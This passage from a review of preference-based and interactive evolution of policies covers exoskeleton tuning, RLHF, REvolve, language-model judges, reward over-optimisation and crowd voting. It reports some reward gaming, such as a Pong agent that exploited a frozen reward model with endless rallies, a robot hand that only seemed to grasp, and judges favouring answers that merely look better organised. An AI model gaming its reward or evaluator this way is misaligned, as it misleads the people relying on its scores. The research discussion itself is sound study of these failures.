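With four or eight features, CMA-ES-IG estimated preferences less accurately than both information gain and the plain CMA-ES it was meant to improve. It was the most accurate with 16 and 32 features, but an alignment of .517 means the estimated preference was about 59 degrees away from the true one, so all three estimates were poor. CMA-ES-IG showed better options than the other two methods at every number of features. With 32 features, it prepared a panel in 5 milliseconds, while information gain took 6.3 seconds, a delay that a user would notice.

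The simulated users valued options by a weighted sum and made errors that matched the program's assumptions, which real people may not do.

Four further simulations covered a spacecraft landing, motorway driving, robot faces and robot voices, each with four features. Information gain was the most accurate in all four. The researchers report that CMA-ES-IG was never more than .03 behind, but their averages for the voices are .801 for CMA-ES-IG and .852 for information gain, a difference of .051. The options CMA-ES-IG showed were again the best in every task.

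They then tested the methods with 14 people and two real robots. One was an arm that handed over a marker, a cup or a spoon, and the other was a small table-top robot called Blossom that moved its head to express happiness, sadness or anger. Participants ranked three movements at a time and used all three methods for each robot, without knowing which was which. Because people in a pilot study had asked to refer back to earlier movements, the researchers added a "Favorite" box where participants could keep one.

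| Participants' opinion | Information gain | CMA-ES | CMA-ES-IG |
|---|---|---|---|
| The robot adapted to me (0 to 8) | 4.48 | 4.69 | 5.18 |
| Easy to use (0 to 8) | 5.13 | 4.87 | 5.50 |
| Overall rank (0 is last, 2 is first) | 0.63 | 0.89 | 1.48 |

CMA-ES-IG scored significantly higher than plain CMA-ES and information gain on adaptation and overall rank. It also scored higher than plain CMA-ES on ease of use, but its lead over information gain was not significant. This fits the idea that ranking is easy when the options look different, whether or not they are improving.

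These results are participants' opinions of the process. People might feel that a robot was adapting to them without ending up with a better handover, and the researchers did not have them compare the three methods' final movements blind. The movements had four and six features, in the range where the simulations suggest that information gain learns more accurately, so participants may have preferred a method that learned slightly less about them but let them see progress. That would still be a good reason to use it, since someone who sees no progress is likely to stop.

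The sample was small and consisted of university students, not the people with limited mobility who might need a robot to hand them a cup. CMA-ES-IG also searched prepared sets of 1,000 handovers and 1,500 gestures for a movement each person liked, which is easier than evolving a controller whose early versions might drop the cup.

### Policies that people wear

An exoskeleton is a powered, wearable frame that helps a person walk. Its policy sets when and how hard it pushes. Engineers usually tune it to reduce the energy the wearer uses, which requires a breathing mask and a long treadmill session. In *Preference-Based Learning for Exoskeleton Gait Optimization*, Tucker, Novoseller and colleagues (2019) instead learned directly from users' preferences, for example about comfort.

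Because the wearer feels the policy, she avoids the problem of judging it from a video. But she can feel only one setting at a time, so she has to compare each with her memory of the previous one.

In *User preference optimization for control of ankle exoskeletons*, Lee, Shetty and colleagues (2023) tuned four parameters this way: the peak force, its timing, and how quickly the force rises and falls. An evolutionary algorithm generated variations of settings that people in an earlier study had liked. A neural network trained on those people's choices ranked the variations, and the exoskeleton tried the highest-ranked one. The wearer then had to choose between that setting and her previous favourite, with no ties allowed.

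Thirteen people took part, though the University of Michigan's *Choosing exoskeleton settings like a Pandora radio station* (2023) reports fourteen. They walked at 1.2 metres per second and made up to 50 choices, and most had settled on one setting by about the 45th. The researchers then compared each person's final setting with ten random but plausible ones. People chose the final setting 88% of the time, compared with the 50% expected by chance.

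Fifty choices is a realistic number by the earlier counting argument, since four parameters need about 13 bits and each choice between two settings supplies at most one. The wearers also started with a network that had already learned from earlier users' preferences which settings were likely to be unpleasant.

Beating a random setting, however, shows only that the final setting is good, not that 50 choices improved on the setting the wearer started with or on one that suits most people. *Shortcomings of human-in-the-loop optimization of an ankle-foot prosthesis emulator* describes one participant who tried five settings of an artificial foot several times per generation, for 23 seconds each, and said whether each was better or worse than the one before. The program combined the answers into scores and used them to produce the next generation. At the end, the participant could switch freely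 between the optimised setting, a generic one and the starting one, and preferred the starting one.

One person's result is not enough to reject the method, and the search may have started near that person's optimum by chance. But the test takes little effort and is more demanding than a comparison with random settings, so it could be routine in any study where people breed policies.

People can also adjust the settings themselves. Schäfer, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *User preference-based human-in-the-loop tuning of exoskeleton assistance during walking*, gave 11 people a thumbstick that controlled four timings of a hip exoskeleton. The participants found a setting they liked in 10.9 minutes on average, after trying a median of 30.5 settings. With that setting, they used 16.6% less energy than when they wore the device without assistance.

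Lee and colleagues' method was probably slower. Schäfer and colleagues estimate that their own participants spent about two-thirds as long on each setting as Lee and colleagues' participants did, which would mean that 50 choices between two settings would take around 45 minutes. But neither study compared the two methods directly, and the studies used different devices.

The thumbstick users also searched unsystematically. They changed one timing at a time in 97.5% of cases, and some moved a timing in only one direction from its starting value. If a later push is comfortable only with a slower rise, a user who changes one timing at a time may never find that combination. CMA-ES varies all the parameters together, so it can learn such connections, as it did with speed and gap. Schäfer and colleagues recommend combining user feedback with an algorithm that guides the exploration.

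### When the wearer is still learning

All these methods assume that a preference stays fixed while the program searches for it. But both the device and the person may need time to settle after each change.

In *Human-in-the-loop*, Wang, Xu and Jones (2025) studied the first problem. A room takes a while to warm up after the heating comes on, so an occupant who answers too soon is judging a temperature that will not last. Their controller adds a small random change to the current setting and asks the occupant whether the room feels better or worse than a moment ago. It then moves the setting a fixed distance in the direction of the change if the answer is "better" and in the opposite direction if "worse".

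They prove that this loop will not drive the system out of control and that the setting ends up near the optimum on average. The remaining error depends on the size of the random changes and on how slowly the system settles. The proof assumes a system that settles by itself when its settings stay constant, a smooth bowl-shaped preference with one optimum, and a user whose errors follow the Bradley–Terry model. In simulations, slower systems overshot the target by more before they settled. They also simulated an occupant's comfort in a heated building, but did not test real people or exoskeletons. A walking person may not meet the first condition, because someone who trips does not return to a steady walk just because the settings stay constant.

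The second problem is that the same push feels different once people have learned to walk with the device. Park and Collins (2026), in *Simultaneous Forward and Inverse Human-in-the-Loop Optimization*, deal with this by using two models. One predicts physical outcomes, such as effort, from the device's settings. The other learns from the person's choices which outcomes she prefers. As she gets used to the device, the first model changes, but the second can stay the same. When the program fits the first model, it gives recent measurements more weight and learns from the data how quickly to discount older ones.

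In simulations with 30 artificial users and eight outcomes, this weighting modestly reduced the prediction error late in the session. The program also used both models to choose its questions. It needed 413 comparisons to predict a user's choice between two outcomes with 10% error, compared with 563 for a more standard method and 958 for random questions. At two minutes per comparison, 413 would still take almost 14 hours. However, many of the choices it had to predict were between outcomes the user liked almost equally, and about 50 comparisons were enough when the differences were clearer.

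The approach depends on measuring the outcomes that users care about. When Park and Collins left out one that mattered to their simulated users, the errors rose sharply, whereas adding irrelevant outcomes did less harm. They have not yet tried the method on people, who may prefer one setting over another partly for reasons that nobody has thought to measure.

CMA-ES can partly adapt to such changes without a model of the body. In the motorway example, the program kept 60% of the old covariance at each step, so after five more rounds a ranking would have less than 8% of its original influence on the shape of the cloud. The mean also moves towards the latest favourites. The search can therefore follow a slow change in the wearer's preference, unless the cloud has already become too narrow.

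The session may be too short for any of this to matter. Park and Collins cite research in which people took about 330 minutes to adapt fully to an exoskeleton, several times as long as 50 choices are likely to take. The setting wearers prefer in the first hour may therefore suit a beginner. Asking the same wearers to compare it with a few alternatives a week later would show whether they still prefer it.

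## Placing a reward or a machine judge between the person and the policy

Lee and colleagues' exoskeleton tried only settings ranked highly by a neural network that had learned from earlier wearers' choices. A program can also learn from one person's choices within a single session. The person judges a few policies, and the program learns to predict those judgements and uses its predictions to sort thousands of policies the person never sees. This can save the person a lot of time, but the search then favours any policy the program scores highly, including those it overrates by mistake.

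### Scoring unseen policies from a ranking

*Preference-Based Policy Learning* (Akrour, Schoenauer and Sebag, 2011) describes such a loop for small robots. The robot demonstrates one policy, and an expert ranks it against all earlier ones. The program fits a score to the whole ranking. The robot then uses that score to search for better policies by itself and demonstrates the best one it finds.

To score a policy, the program needs a description of its behaviour, which a network's weights do not provide. Akrour and colleagues used the robot's log of sensor readings and motor commands instead. The program groups similar moments into states and records the share of its time that the robot spent in each. The score is a weighted sum,

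J = w₁μ₁ + w₂μ₂ + … ,

where each μ is the share of time in one state and each w is the value of that state. The program looks for the smallest weights that put every policy at least one point above those ranked below it, and it pays a penalty wherever it falls short.

Suppose robot A spends 60% of its time driving along an open corridor and 40% scraping along walls, while B spends 20% and 80%. The expert prefers A. If the program allows no shortfall, the smallest weights are +1.25 for the corridor and −1.25 for the walls, so A scores 0.25 and B scores −0.75. A new policy that spends 90% of its time in the corridor would score 1.0 before the expert had seen it. But a robot that drove up and down the same stretch of corridor would score nearly 1.25. The program would learn that this high score was a mistake only after the robot demonstrated the policy and the expert ranked it low.

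In the maze experiment, the robot tried 70 variations for every policy it demonstrated. The search also gave a bonus for behaviour unlike anything the expert had seen, because the learned score gives no credit for unfamiliar states. Averaged over 41 runs, the robot reached the goal after 39 demonstrations, compared with 140 when policies were selected by the expert's preferences alone. In a second task, where two robots had to explore an arena together, using the learned score required about a tenth as many demonstrations. In the maze, the score no longer reduced the number of demonstrations when the program described policies by their network weights.

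The expert in both tests was a program. In the maze, it preferred whichever robot got closer to the goal or reached it sooner. In the arena, it preferred the policy whose two robots covered more ground while they were near each other. A human expert would have to do more judging than the number of demonstrations suggests. Sorting 39 policies one at a time can take 171 comparisons, even with an efficient method. Direct selection only compares each new policy with the best so far, so 140 policies take 139 comparisons. The learned score would save the expert from watching about 100 robots, but it could require up to 32 more comparisons.

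### From whole runs to two-second clips

Christiano and colleagues say that their method follows the same basic approach as Akrour's later work. They replaced the weighted sum with a neural network, the evolutionary search with reinforcement learning, and whole runs with short clips. Three processes run at once. The policy is trained to increase its predicted reward, the program sends people pairs of clips from that training to compare, and the reward model keeps adjusting to fit all the answers so far.

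The reward model gives each moment of a clip a number, and the clip's value is the sum of those numbers. The Bradley–Terry model predicts that people will choose the clip with the higher sum 73% of the time when the difference is 1. Christiano and colleagues also assume that one answer in ten is random, which lowers this prediction to 71% and caps all predictions at 95%. Without this assumption, a single careless click on an obvious pair could badly distort the reward model.

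Short clips make it easier to work out what the person liked. If she prefers one two-minute drive to another, the reason could lie anywhere in the two minutes. Christiano and colleagues collected about a hundred times as many comparisons as Akrour's later experiments, but used less than ten times as much human time. People took 3 to 5 seconds per pair and between 30 minutes and 5 hours per task. About an hour of feedback taught a simulated robot to do a backflip, a behavior for which it is hard to write a reward function. On some tasks, policies trained on human answers beat policies trained on the task's own reward. Christiano and colleagues suggest that people may reward useful intermediate steps that the original reward does not count.

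A two-second clip also leaves out what happens before and after it. A viewer can see a car brake sharply, but not that it had been following another car too closely for the previous minute. People can misjudge even what they do see, such as a robot hand that only seemed to grasp its object, and the reward model learns from those wrong answers as readily as from correct ones.

Choosing the questions well could reduce the work further. Christiano and colleagues trained several reward models and asked people about the pairs on which the models disagreed most, but on some tasks this did worse than asking at random. *Efficient Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback via Bayesian Preference Inference* (Cercola, Capretti and Formentin, 2025) estimates the reward model's uncertainty from its last layer alone, which takes much less computation. Its program pairs the candidate it rates highest with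 either another strong candidate or one whose chances against it are uncertain. The program needed the fewest questions when it mixed these two aims equally.

They tested this with a mathematical function in place of the person. With five parameters, their method matched the final error of preferential Bayesian optimisation, an established method, with 200 fewer comparisons. But with ten parameters, they gave it a budget of 4,000 comparisons. A person would need almost four and a half hours to answer them all at four seconds each, and more than 22 hours with 20-second clips.

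### When the score rises and the behaviour gets worse

A reward model keeps using old answers. If the user who wants calm driving rejected tailgating in the first generation, that choice still affects the score in the twentieth, whereas plain selection discards it along with the losing car. This helps as long as her taste stays the same. If she later decides that very long gaps are annoying, her early choices will keep raising the scores of cars that leave them, until the program drops those choices or gives them less weight.

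When a person selects policies directly, a careless choice sets the search back by about a generation. A reward model repeats the same mistake every time, and a search that tests thousands of policies is likely to find it.

Suppose the score is sensible for 99% of candidates, but the other 1% have a flaw that earns them a very high score. Someone checking random candidates would probably call the score excellent. But if the program generates nine candidates in each of 20 generations, there is an 84% chance that at least one of the 180 has the flaw (1 − 0.99¹⁸⁰). That candidate becomes a parent, and its children inherit the flaw.

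Researchers call this reward over-optimisation. Gao, Schulman and Hilton measured it in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022). They needed more judgements than people could provide, so a large reward model took the place of the person and they trained smaller ones on its answers. They then used a small model's score to improve a language model's responses, either by reinforcement learning or by generating n responses and keeping the best, which amounts to one generation of selection. At first, both models' scores rose. With further optimisation, the small model's score kept rising while the large model's levelled off and then fell. For best-of-n selection, the gain according to the large model followed

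gain = d × (α − βd),

where d measures how far selection has moved the responses from the original ones, and α and β depend on the reward model. The gain is greatest at d = α/2β. At twice that distance it has vanished, although the small model still reports progress. Larger reward models and more comparisons led to better results but did not remove the problem.

The obvious remedy is to keep asking people about the policy's latest behaviour. Christiano and colleagues found that this prevented the policy from exploiting weaknesses in the learned reward. When they stopped updating the reward model, an agent playing Pong sometimes learned to avoid losing points without scoring, which led to endless rallies. Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi tested repeated retraining for language models in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (2025). Over-optimisation decreased with each round, but so did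 the gains, and policies that over-optimised early often failed to recover unless training restarted from the original model. By 2025 the problem was more manageable, but designers still could not collect the comparisons once and then optimise indefinitely.

### Evolving the reward function

The program can also evolve the reward function instead of the policy, while a person still does the selecting. *REvolve* (Hazra, Sygkounas and colleagues, 2024) does this with reward functions written as short Python programs. A reward function for driving might add up terms for speed, smooth steering and distance from the centre of the road. The language model GPT-4 writes 16 such programs from a description of the task and a list of allowed variables. Reinforcement learning then trains a separate policy with each one.

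People watch videos of two policies, each 30 to 40 seconds long, and choose the better one or declare a tie. They also tick boxes to mark what was satisfactory and what needs work. The system turns the ticks into sentences and adds them to GPT-4's instructions for altering the reward function. Half the time, GPT-4 rewrites one term of one parent reward function, such as the term for smooth steering. Otherwise, it combines the best terms of two parents.

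A new reward function survives if its policy is at least as good as the average in its part of the population. The population is split into 13 parts so that one early success does not take over all of it, and the parts occasionally exchange members.

To turn choices into fitness, Hazra and colleagues borrowed the Elo system from chess. Every policy starts with a rating of 1500. If policies A and B have ratings R_A and R_B, A's expected result is

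E_A = 1 / (1 + 10^((R_B − R_A)/400)).

After the comparison, A's rating changes by 32 × (result − E_A), where the result is 1 for a win, 0.5 for a tie and 0 for a loss. B's rating changes by the same amount in the opposite direction. Suppose A has 1580 points and B has 1500. A's expected result, E_A, is 0.61, so if the viewer prefers B, A loses 32 × 0.61 = 19.6 points and falls to 1560.4, while B rises to 1519.6. If she prefers A, A gains only 12.4 points.

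Elo ratings use the Bradley–Terry model on a different scale, where a 400-point lead means odds of ten to one that people will prefer the higher-rated policy. People compare new policies with old ones, so ratings from different generations stay on roughly the same scale.

The three tasks were driving through a simulated neighbourhood, running with a simulated humanoid, and opening a door with a simulated five-fingered hand. Ten people took part in each generation and judged 20 pairs each, which makes 1,400 comparisons over seven generations. The main rival was Eureka, an earlier system in which a language model also writes reward functions but which keeps only the best one from each generation and alters that. Hazra and colleagues gave Eureka the same number of candidates and the same human feedback. They also ran both systems with automatic feedback and a handwritten fitness function. A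 fresh group of people then compared the best policies:

| Source of the policy | Driving | Running | Opening a door |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human driver | 1586 | – | – |
| REvolve | 1575 | 1586 | 1594 |
| REvolve, automatic feedback | 1529 | 1514 | 1524 |
| Eureka, human feedback | 1499 | 1557 | 1522 |
| Eureka, automatic feedback | 1411 | 1434 | 1443 |
| Reward function written by experts | 1397 | 1407 | 1415 |

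REvolve came first among the automated methods on every task. According to the Elo formula, viewers would prefer its driving to Eureka's 61% of the time and to the human driver's 48% of the time. They would prefer its running to Eureka's only 54% of the time. These percentages are rough, because all ratings start at 1500 and the final values depend on how many comparisons people make and in what order. The researchers also ran each search with only two random seeds because training took so many resources.

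A policy can drive almost as well as a human in short videos and still be less safe. Hazra and colleagues used the best driving reward to train new policies in two unfamiliar settings. In a new landscape, the car lasted 1,146 of 1,500 steps on average, while the human driver completed them all. In heavier traffic, it lasted 135 of 1,000. Yet the handwritten fitness function gave it 0.68 in traffic, not far below the human driver's 0.75, so the score alone gave little sign that the car kept failing so early. Hazra and colleagues suspect that its vision system sometimes missed oncoming cars, a problem that a better reward function would not have fixed.

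The REvolve paper also argues that its method needs far less human data than RLHF, citing a video dataset with 650,000 clips. This overstates the difference, because Christiano's group needed only about 1,300 comparisons for Enduro. That is roughly as many as REvolve used, and each took a few seconds, while REvolve's took half a minute or more. REvolve's more convincing advantage is that people can read the reward function it produces. When a passenger complains about jerky steering, a particular line of code changes, and an engineer can check whether the change makes sense.

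REvolve also has people judge each policy after it has trained fully on its reward function, so they can reject a policy that has found a loophole, along with its reward function. They will miss loopholes that do not show in 40 seconds of video.

The approach takes a lot of computing. One generation of driving policies took about 50 hours on 16 data-centre GPUs, so seven generations took about two weeks. Most of the improvement came in the first five generations.

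### Letting a model of the user choose

In these systems, a reward guides the training of policies and the person judges the finished ones. In interactive evolution, a model of the user can also take over the selection. In *Accelerating Human-Computer Collaborative Search through Learning Comparative and Predictive User Models*, Hornby and Bongard (2012) tested two such models in a system called The Approximate User.

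The system stores every choice as an arrow from the preferred design to the rejected one. If the user picks 3 drawings from a panel of 15, each beats the 12 she left out, so one panel gives 36 arrows. The program also follows chains of arrows, so if she once preferred C to D and now prefers G to C, it infers that she would prefer G to D, although she has never seen the two together. This produces more comparisons from the same choices, but it assumes that her preferences never form a cycle like the one in the NERO tournament results.

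The first model, the comparator, predicts which of two designs the user would choose. The second predicts a score for each design. To create its training scores, the program puts every design that nothing has beaten in the top layer, removes those designs, and repeats until none are left. The program then uses one of the two models as the fitness function for 25 generations between panels. With 15 drawings on the screen, that means nearly 1,900 candidates for each panel the user sees.

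Hornby and Bongard report that the system was up to 2.7 times faster than ordinary interactive evolution and 15 times more reliable at producing nearly optimal results. The comparator was faster than the score predictor, possibly because the layers impose differences that the user never expressed. She may find two designs in different layers equally good.

The user was again a program. Its target was a square made of four connected lines, and it judged each drawing by its gap, side lengths and angles. It applied the same criteria every time, without fatigue or mistakes, so the experiment shows how much a model can speed up a search when the user is perfectly consistent. With real people, the model would have to learn from less reliable choices, but people would also benefit more from seeing fewer panels.

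### A language model at the gate

Both of those user models start with no knowledge of the user. A large language model can judge candidates from the start because its training has exposed it to a great deal of human opinion. *Reward-Free Evolving Agents via Pairwise Validator* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, July 2026) tested such a judge on agents made of either a language model and its instructions or a piece of code. Evolution rewrites the instructions or the code, but not the language model's weights.

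The program uses the judge to decide whether to keep a new version. The new version (the child) and its parent both attempt the same three training examples. For each example, the judge receives the task and both outputs and picks the better output. The child enters the population if it wins at least as many comparisons as its parent.

Liu and colleagues built two main versions. *Adaptive Focus* sets the judge's criterion (the correct answer, sound reasoning or overall quality) and reviews it every ten rounds. It still uses labelled examples to decide which members of the population become parents. *Soft Elo* removes those labels too. The judge compares the child with its parent and three other members of the population, and the verdicts update Elo ratings that determine each member's chance of becoming a parent.

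The experiments covered ten tasks. Six evolved instructions with an existing system called GEPA: answering questions that combine several facts, checking claims, following precise instructions, rewriting requests to remove private information, and solving two sets of mathematics problems. The other four evolved code, for example to pack circles into a space or schedule transactions. In each case, the baseline was the same system using its normal reward.

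The main result for instructions covers four tasks and five agents, which makes 20 comparisons. Liu and colleagues emphasise that the judge matched or beat the normal reward in all 20. But for each comparison they took the best of six versions of the judge after seeing the test scores. If every version had an independent 50% chance of beating the normal reward, the best of six would still win 98% of the time. Counting each version separately gives a more useful picture:

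| What made the decisions | Better than the normal reward | Equal | Worse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instructions: Adaptive Focus | 17 | 0 | 3 |
| Instructions: Soft Elo | 12 | 1 | 7 |
| Code: judge compares pairs, no reward | 4 | 0 | 6 |
| Code: judge compares pairs, reward still chooses parents | 6 | 1 | 3 |
| Code: judge scores one candidate at a time | 2 | 0 | 8 |

Adaptive Focus gained about 3 percentage points on average. Soft Elo gained less than 1 point but used no labels in selection, which might be good enough where labels are expensive. For code, a judge without any reward usually did worse than the normal method. In eight cases out of ten, it did better when it compared two candidates than when it scored them separately, which supports the earlier argument for asking people to make comparisons.

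Some of the failures were large. On the privacy task, one agent's score fell from 79.2 with the normal reward to 66.0 with Adaptive Focus. On the multi-fact questions, another fell from 77.0 to 59.3 with Soft Elo. Chance also has a big effect on the scores, since most of the test sets had only 30 to 50 examples. When Liu and colleagues repeated Soft Elo on the multi-fact questions with three random seeds, the scores were 57.6, 68.4 and 61.2.

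It is also unclear whether the judge replaced the reward. An appendix places it after GEPA's own check on whether the child scored higher than its parent, and a diagram shows the child passing both tests before it proceeds. If the experiments ran this way, the judge was an additional filter. Even with Soft Elo, the researchers used labelled examples to pick the version they finally tested. The judge also raised the number of language model calls to about 1.7 times the usual number with Adaptive Focus and 2.4 times with Soft Elo.

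One of Liu and colleagues' findings suggests that over-optimisation remains a problem in 2026, even without a learned reward. On the instruction-following task, evolution with the normal reward reached the top of the range on its 30 validation examples but scored only 78.3 on the test, while Adaptive Focus scored 88.9. Liu and colleagues think that selection had exploited the small validation set and that pairwise judgement is less vulnerable to this. Their explanation of the low test score is plausible, but the claim about pairwise judgement is less certain because Adaptive Focus chose its parents with the same 30 examples.

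### Does the judge still agree with the person?

Liu and colleagues did not compare their judge's verdicts with people's. They cite earlier research in which language models agreed closely with people when judging pairs of responses from a wide range of tasks. They also replaced the judge with models from other families, partly to check that a model was not favouring its own work. Adaptive Focus beat the normal reward on three of four tasks with Claude Haiku 4.5 as the judge, and on two with Gemma-4.

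Those tests show whether the verdicts lead to higher scores. For tasks with right answers, that is arguably a better test than agreement with people. But it gives little evidence of how well a judge would assess calm driving or a timid Mario, where the person's opinion is the only standard. A judge that is excellent at recognising correct answers could still rate the calmness of a drive differently from the passenger.

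Agreement with people on average is not enough either, because two passengers may want different things. Kruse and Connor (2016), in *Multi-agent evolutionary systems for the generation of complex virtual worlds*, propose a software agent that predicts one designer's choices as she breeds layouts for virtual cities, compares its predictions with her choices, and learns from the difference. As long as she is still choosing, this check requires no extra work from her.

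Once the person stops judging candidates, nothing in the loop shows whether the machine judge still agrees with her. People may have confirmed its verdicts on ordinary candidates, but evolution produces increasingly unusual ones and keeps those the judge prefers. The over-optimisation experiments give good reason to expect agreement to decline. However, learned reward models and prompted language models may fail at different rates, and none of the experiments with machine judges described here measured agreement with people from one generation to the next.

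The runs by Liu and colleagues hint at how a judge could drift. The judge's instructions tended to move from accuracy towards overall quality, which includes clarity and formatting, so a search could make progress by producing answers that merely look better organised. A different problem arose when Earle and colleagues replaced Picbreeder's users with vision-language models, which kept returning to similar images.

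A designer could measure the drift by asking the person to judge some current pairs every few generations without seeing the machine's verdicts. If the person and the machine judge agree on 45 of 50 pairs, the true rate of agreement is probably within about 8 points of 90%. Pairs of near-identical candidates would make the judge look worse than it is, because the person would be guessing. A more revealing test is to ask whether she prefers the judge's latest favourite to one from five generations earlier. If the judge reports steady improvement but she picks the newer policy only half the time, the search has stopped making progress that she can see. If she starts to prefer the older one, the program should go back to it and collect new choices from her before continuing.

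## Selection by many people

One user has limited time to make choices, but a program can spread the work over many people. Each person judges a few candidates and leaves before getting tired, so the search can run for thousands of generations instead of 10 or 20. However, a crowd has no consistent standard. If one passenger likes long gaps and the next likes short ones, their choices contradict each other, even though both know exactly what they want.

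Some systems combine many people's judgements of the same candidates, so one person's taste can cancel out another's. Picbreeder partly avoided this problem because its users branched from one another's pictures but each chose for themselves.

### Breeding music by public vote

The DarwinTunes project at Imperial College London tested how far selection by a crowd could evolve music. *Evolution of Music by Public Choice* (MacCallum, Mauch and colleagues, 2012) reports that 6,931 people rated short loops of electronic music over 2,513 generations.

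Imperial College London's *On the origin of music by means of natural selection* (2012) describes a population of 100 loops, each eight seconds long. Listeners rated them on a five-point scale from "I can't stand it!" to "I love it!". Once a batch of 20 loops had ratings, the program paired the ten most popular. Each pair produced four children, which mixed the parents' musical elements and had some random mutations. The 20 children replaced the whole batch, so each generation renewed a fifth of the population.

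According to New Atlas' *Winners in sonic experiment prosper and evolve, losers become extinct*, all the loops descended from two random founders, whose offspring bred for 100 generations before anyone rated them. Listeners could not see one another's ratings.

The public gave 85,533 ratings. One person would need 190 hours of nonstop listening to rate that many loops, but the average participant rated about 12. The program produced 50,480 loops, so each got an average of 1.7 ratings. One or two people's taste usually decided whether a loop would breed, and a promising loop could easily die out because it reached a listener who disliked it. The search could tolerate such mistakes because thousands of later selections followed.

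These ratings could not show whether the music was improving, because the listeners changed and may have become harder to please. The researchers picked 2,000 loops at random from the whole history and asked people to rate them without knowing each loop's age. Average appeal rose quickly for the first 500 to 600 generations and then levelled off. Software measurements of chord clarity and rhythmic complexity followed the same pattern.

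The researchers also bred some loops without human selection. By generation 100, the loops people had selected had much clearer chords and more complex rhythms than these controls, so the early improvement was due to the listeners' choices and not just to repeated mixing and mutation.

### Why the music stopped improving

A plateau like this could occur because the listeners' tastes cancel out, because the loops are already as good as eight seconds of such music can be, or because the children don't inherit what people liked about their parents.

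MacCallum and colleagues investigated this with the Price equation, which splits the change between two generations into a part due to selection and a part due to transmission from parent to child. Nettle (2020), in *Selection, adaptation, inheritance and design in human culture*, writes it essentially as

w̄ × Δz̄ = cov(w, z) + E(w × Δz).

Here z is a trait, such as a loop's appeal, and Δz̄ is the change in its average from one generation to the next. A loop's fitness w is the number of children it contributes to, and w̄ is the average fitness. The covariance cov(w, z) is positive if more appealing loops have more children. In the last term, Δz is the difference in z between a parent and its children, and E is the average over all parents.

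Suppose four loops have appeal scores of 1, 2, 3 and 4, which average 2.5. The program breeds from the best two, and both contribute to all four children. The fitness values are then 0, 0, 4 and 4, so the mean fitness w̄ is 2, and the covariance between fitness and appeal is also 2. Selection contributes the covariance divided by w̄, which is +1, the difference between the parents' average of 3.5 and the population's 2.5. The music improves by that full point if the children also average 3.5, because transmission then contributes nothing. If the children average only 2.5, transmission contributes −1 and the music does not improve, even though the listeners chose just as well.

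MacCallum and colleagues found that the plateau occurred mostly because transmission became less faithful, leaving children too different from their parents. Scientific American's *How Listeners Shape the Evolution of Music* adds that the loops had not reached the mix of chord clarity and rhythmic complexity that the researchers estimated people would like best. This suggests that the music could still have improved.

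The equation measures how much the children lose but does not explain why. MacCallum told New Atlas that random mixing probably broke up good combinations as the tunes grew more complex. For example, a child might inherit two basslines and no melody. Another possibility is that pleasing music is fragile, so that even small mutations spoil it. The team later changed the program to mix like with like.

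Another objection is that the result may not apply outside DarwinTunes. Claidière, Kirby and Sperber (2012), in *Effect of psychological bias separates cultural from biological evolution*, point out that selection mattered so much in DarwinTunes because changes between generations were rare and random. When people pass on songs or words, they change them in consistent directions. In Nettle's simulation of 1,000 singers over 20 generations, songs became simpler when singers preferred to learn simple ones, but also when singers chose their teachers at random and forgot some details. Songs became simpler even when singers preferred complex ones, as long as they forgot enough.

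This objection matters for policies when a language model makes the changes, as GPT-4 did when it rewrote reward functions for REvolve. If GPT-4 tends to write rewards for smooth steering, the cars could steer more smoothly over the generations even if people voted at random. A control run with randomly chosen parents, like the one in DarwinTunes, would show whether this happens.

DarwinTunes bred loops of music, which listeners could hear in full, so its lessons apply to policies only by analogy. Still, if progress stalls, a designer can run the same check on policies by asking people to compare recent parents with their children and with the candidates that did not breed. If the parents are clearly better than their children, smaller mutations or less crossover should help more than adding voters. If the parents are no better than the rejected candidates, the problem is in the voting.

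### When most people's second choice wins

Voting can go wrong even when everyone is consistent, because the way a program combines the votes can decide who wins. Imagine that 100 passengers compare three driving policies, called Brisk, Steady and Slow:

| | 55 passengers | 45 passengers |
|---|---|---|
| First choice | Brisk | Steady |
| Second choice | Steady | Slow |
| Third choice | Slow | Brisk |

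Brisk is the first choice of a majority and beats each of the others by 55 to 45. But if the program pools all the comparisons and counts how often each policy wins, Steady comes out ahead because nobody ranks it last, even though most people rank it second. Steady gets 45% of the votes against Brisk and 100% against Slow, for an average of 72.5%. Brisk averages 55% and Slow 22.5%.

Ranking options by their average share of wins is equivalent to the Borda count, a voting rule. A reward model fitted to the same comparisons gives the same order. With Brisk's score set at 0, the best-fitting Bradley–Terry scores are about 0.53 for Steady and −0.99 for Slow. These scores imply that passengers would choose Steady over Brisk 63% of the time, but only 45% do. The model gives each policy a single score, and no set of three scores can reproduce all three results, so the fit is only approximate.

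Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, prove that a Bradley–Terry reward model ranks options by their Borda count when it is trained on answers from people with different preferences, without a record of who gave which answer. The proof assumes unlimited data, a model that can give each option any score, and pairs drawn with equal probability. The researchers use the term *hidden context* for anything that affects people's answers but is missing from the model's input, such as a person's identity or the day of the week. A single passenger who is in a hurry on Mondays can therefore create the same problem as a group of people with different preferences.

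The Borda winner, Steady, may well be the better compromise if 45 passengers find Brisk frightening and the other 55 are nearly as happy with Steady, but Brisk may be better if those 55 find Steady unbearably dull. We can't tell which is better from the comparisons alone, because they don't record how strongly anyone feels. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that no method can always recover the option with the highest average value from such data. They also show that the Borda order matches the order by average value when people's deviations from the average follow the same pattern for every option, as ordinary random errors might.

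Their example of a harmful result is a chatbot that advises students on college admissions. Most of its users come from wealthy families and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, an American grant for students from low-income families. A reward model trained on their choices therefore leads the chatbot to mention the grant less often. This makes the answers slightly better for the majority, but some poorer students lose information they need to pay for college.

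The Borda count also depends on which other options are available. If the program never showed Slow, Brisk would beat Steady by 55 to 45. Brisk would also win if the population contained a slightly worse copy of it that everyone ranked directly below the original. Brisk would then beat its copy 100 to 0 and average 70%, while Steady would fall to 63%. Evolution keeps producing such copies, so the favourite could change from one generation to the next even if nobody's preferences changed.

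Siththaranjan and colleagues point out that people can also influence the result by lying. If 36 of Brisk's 55 supporters pretended to like Steady least, Steady's average would fall to 54.5% and Brisk would win.

In practice, an evolving population does not meet all the conditions of the proof. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026), a survey, cites Dai and Fleisig's observation that an election has a fixed list of candidates, whereas a language model can produce a vast range of responses and changes while people are still judging it. An evolutionary program also shows people mainly its newest candidates, rather than every pair equally often. The reward model would still have to combine conflicting answers, but the resulting rule might not match any named voting rule.

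### Separating, showing or settling disagreement

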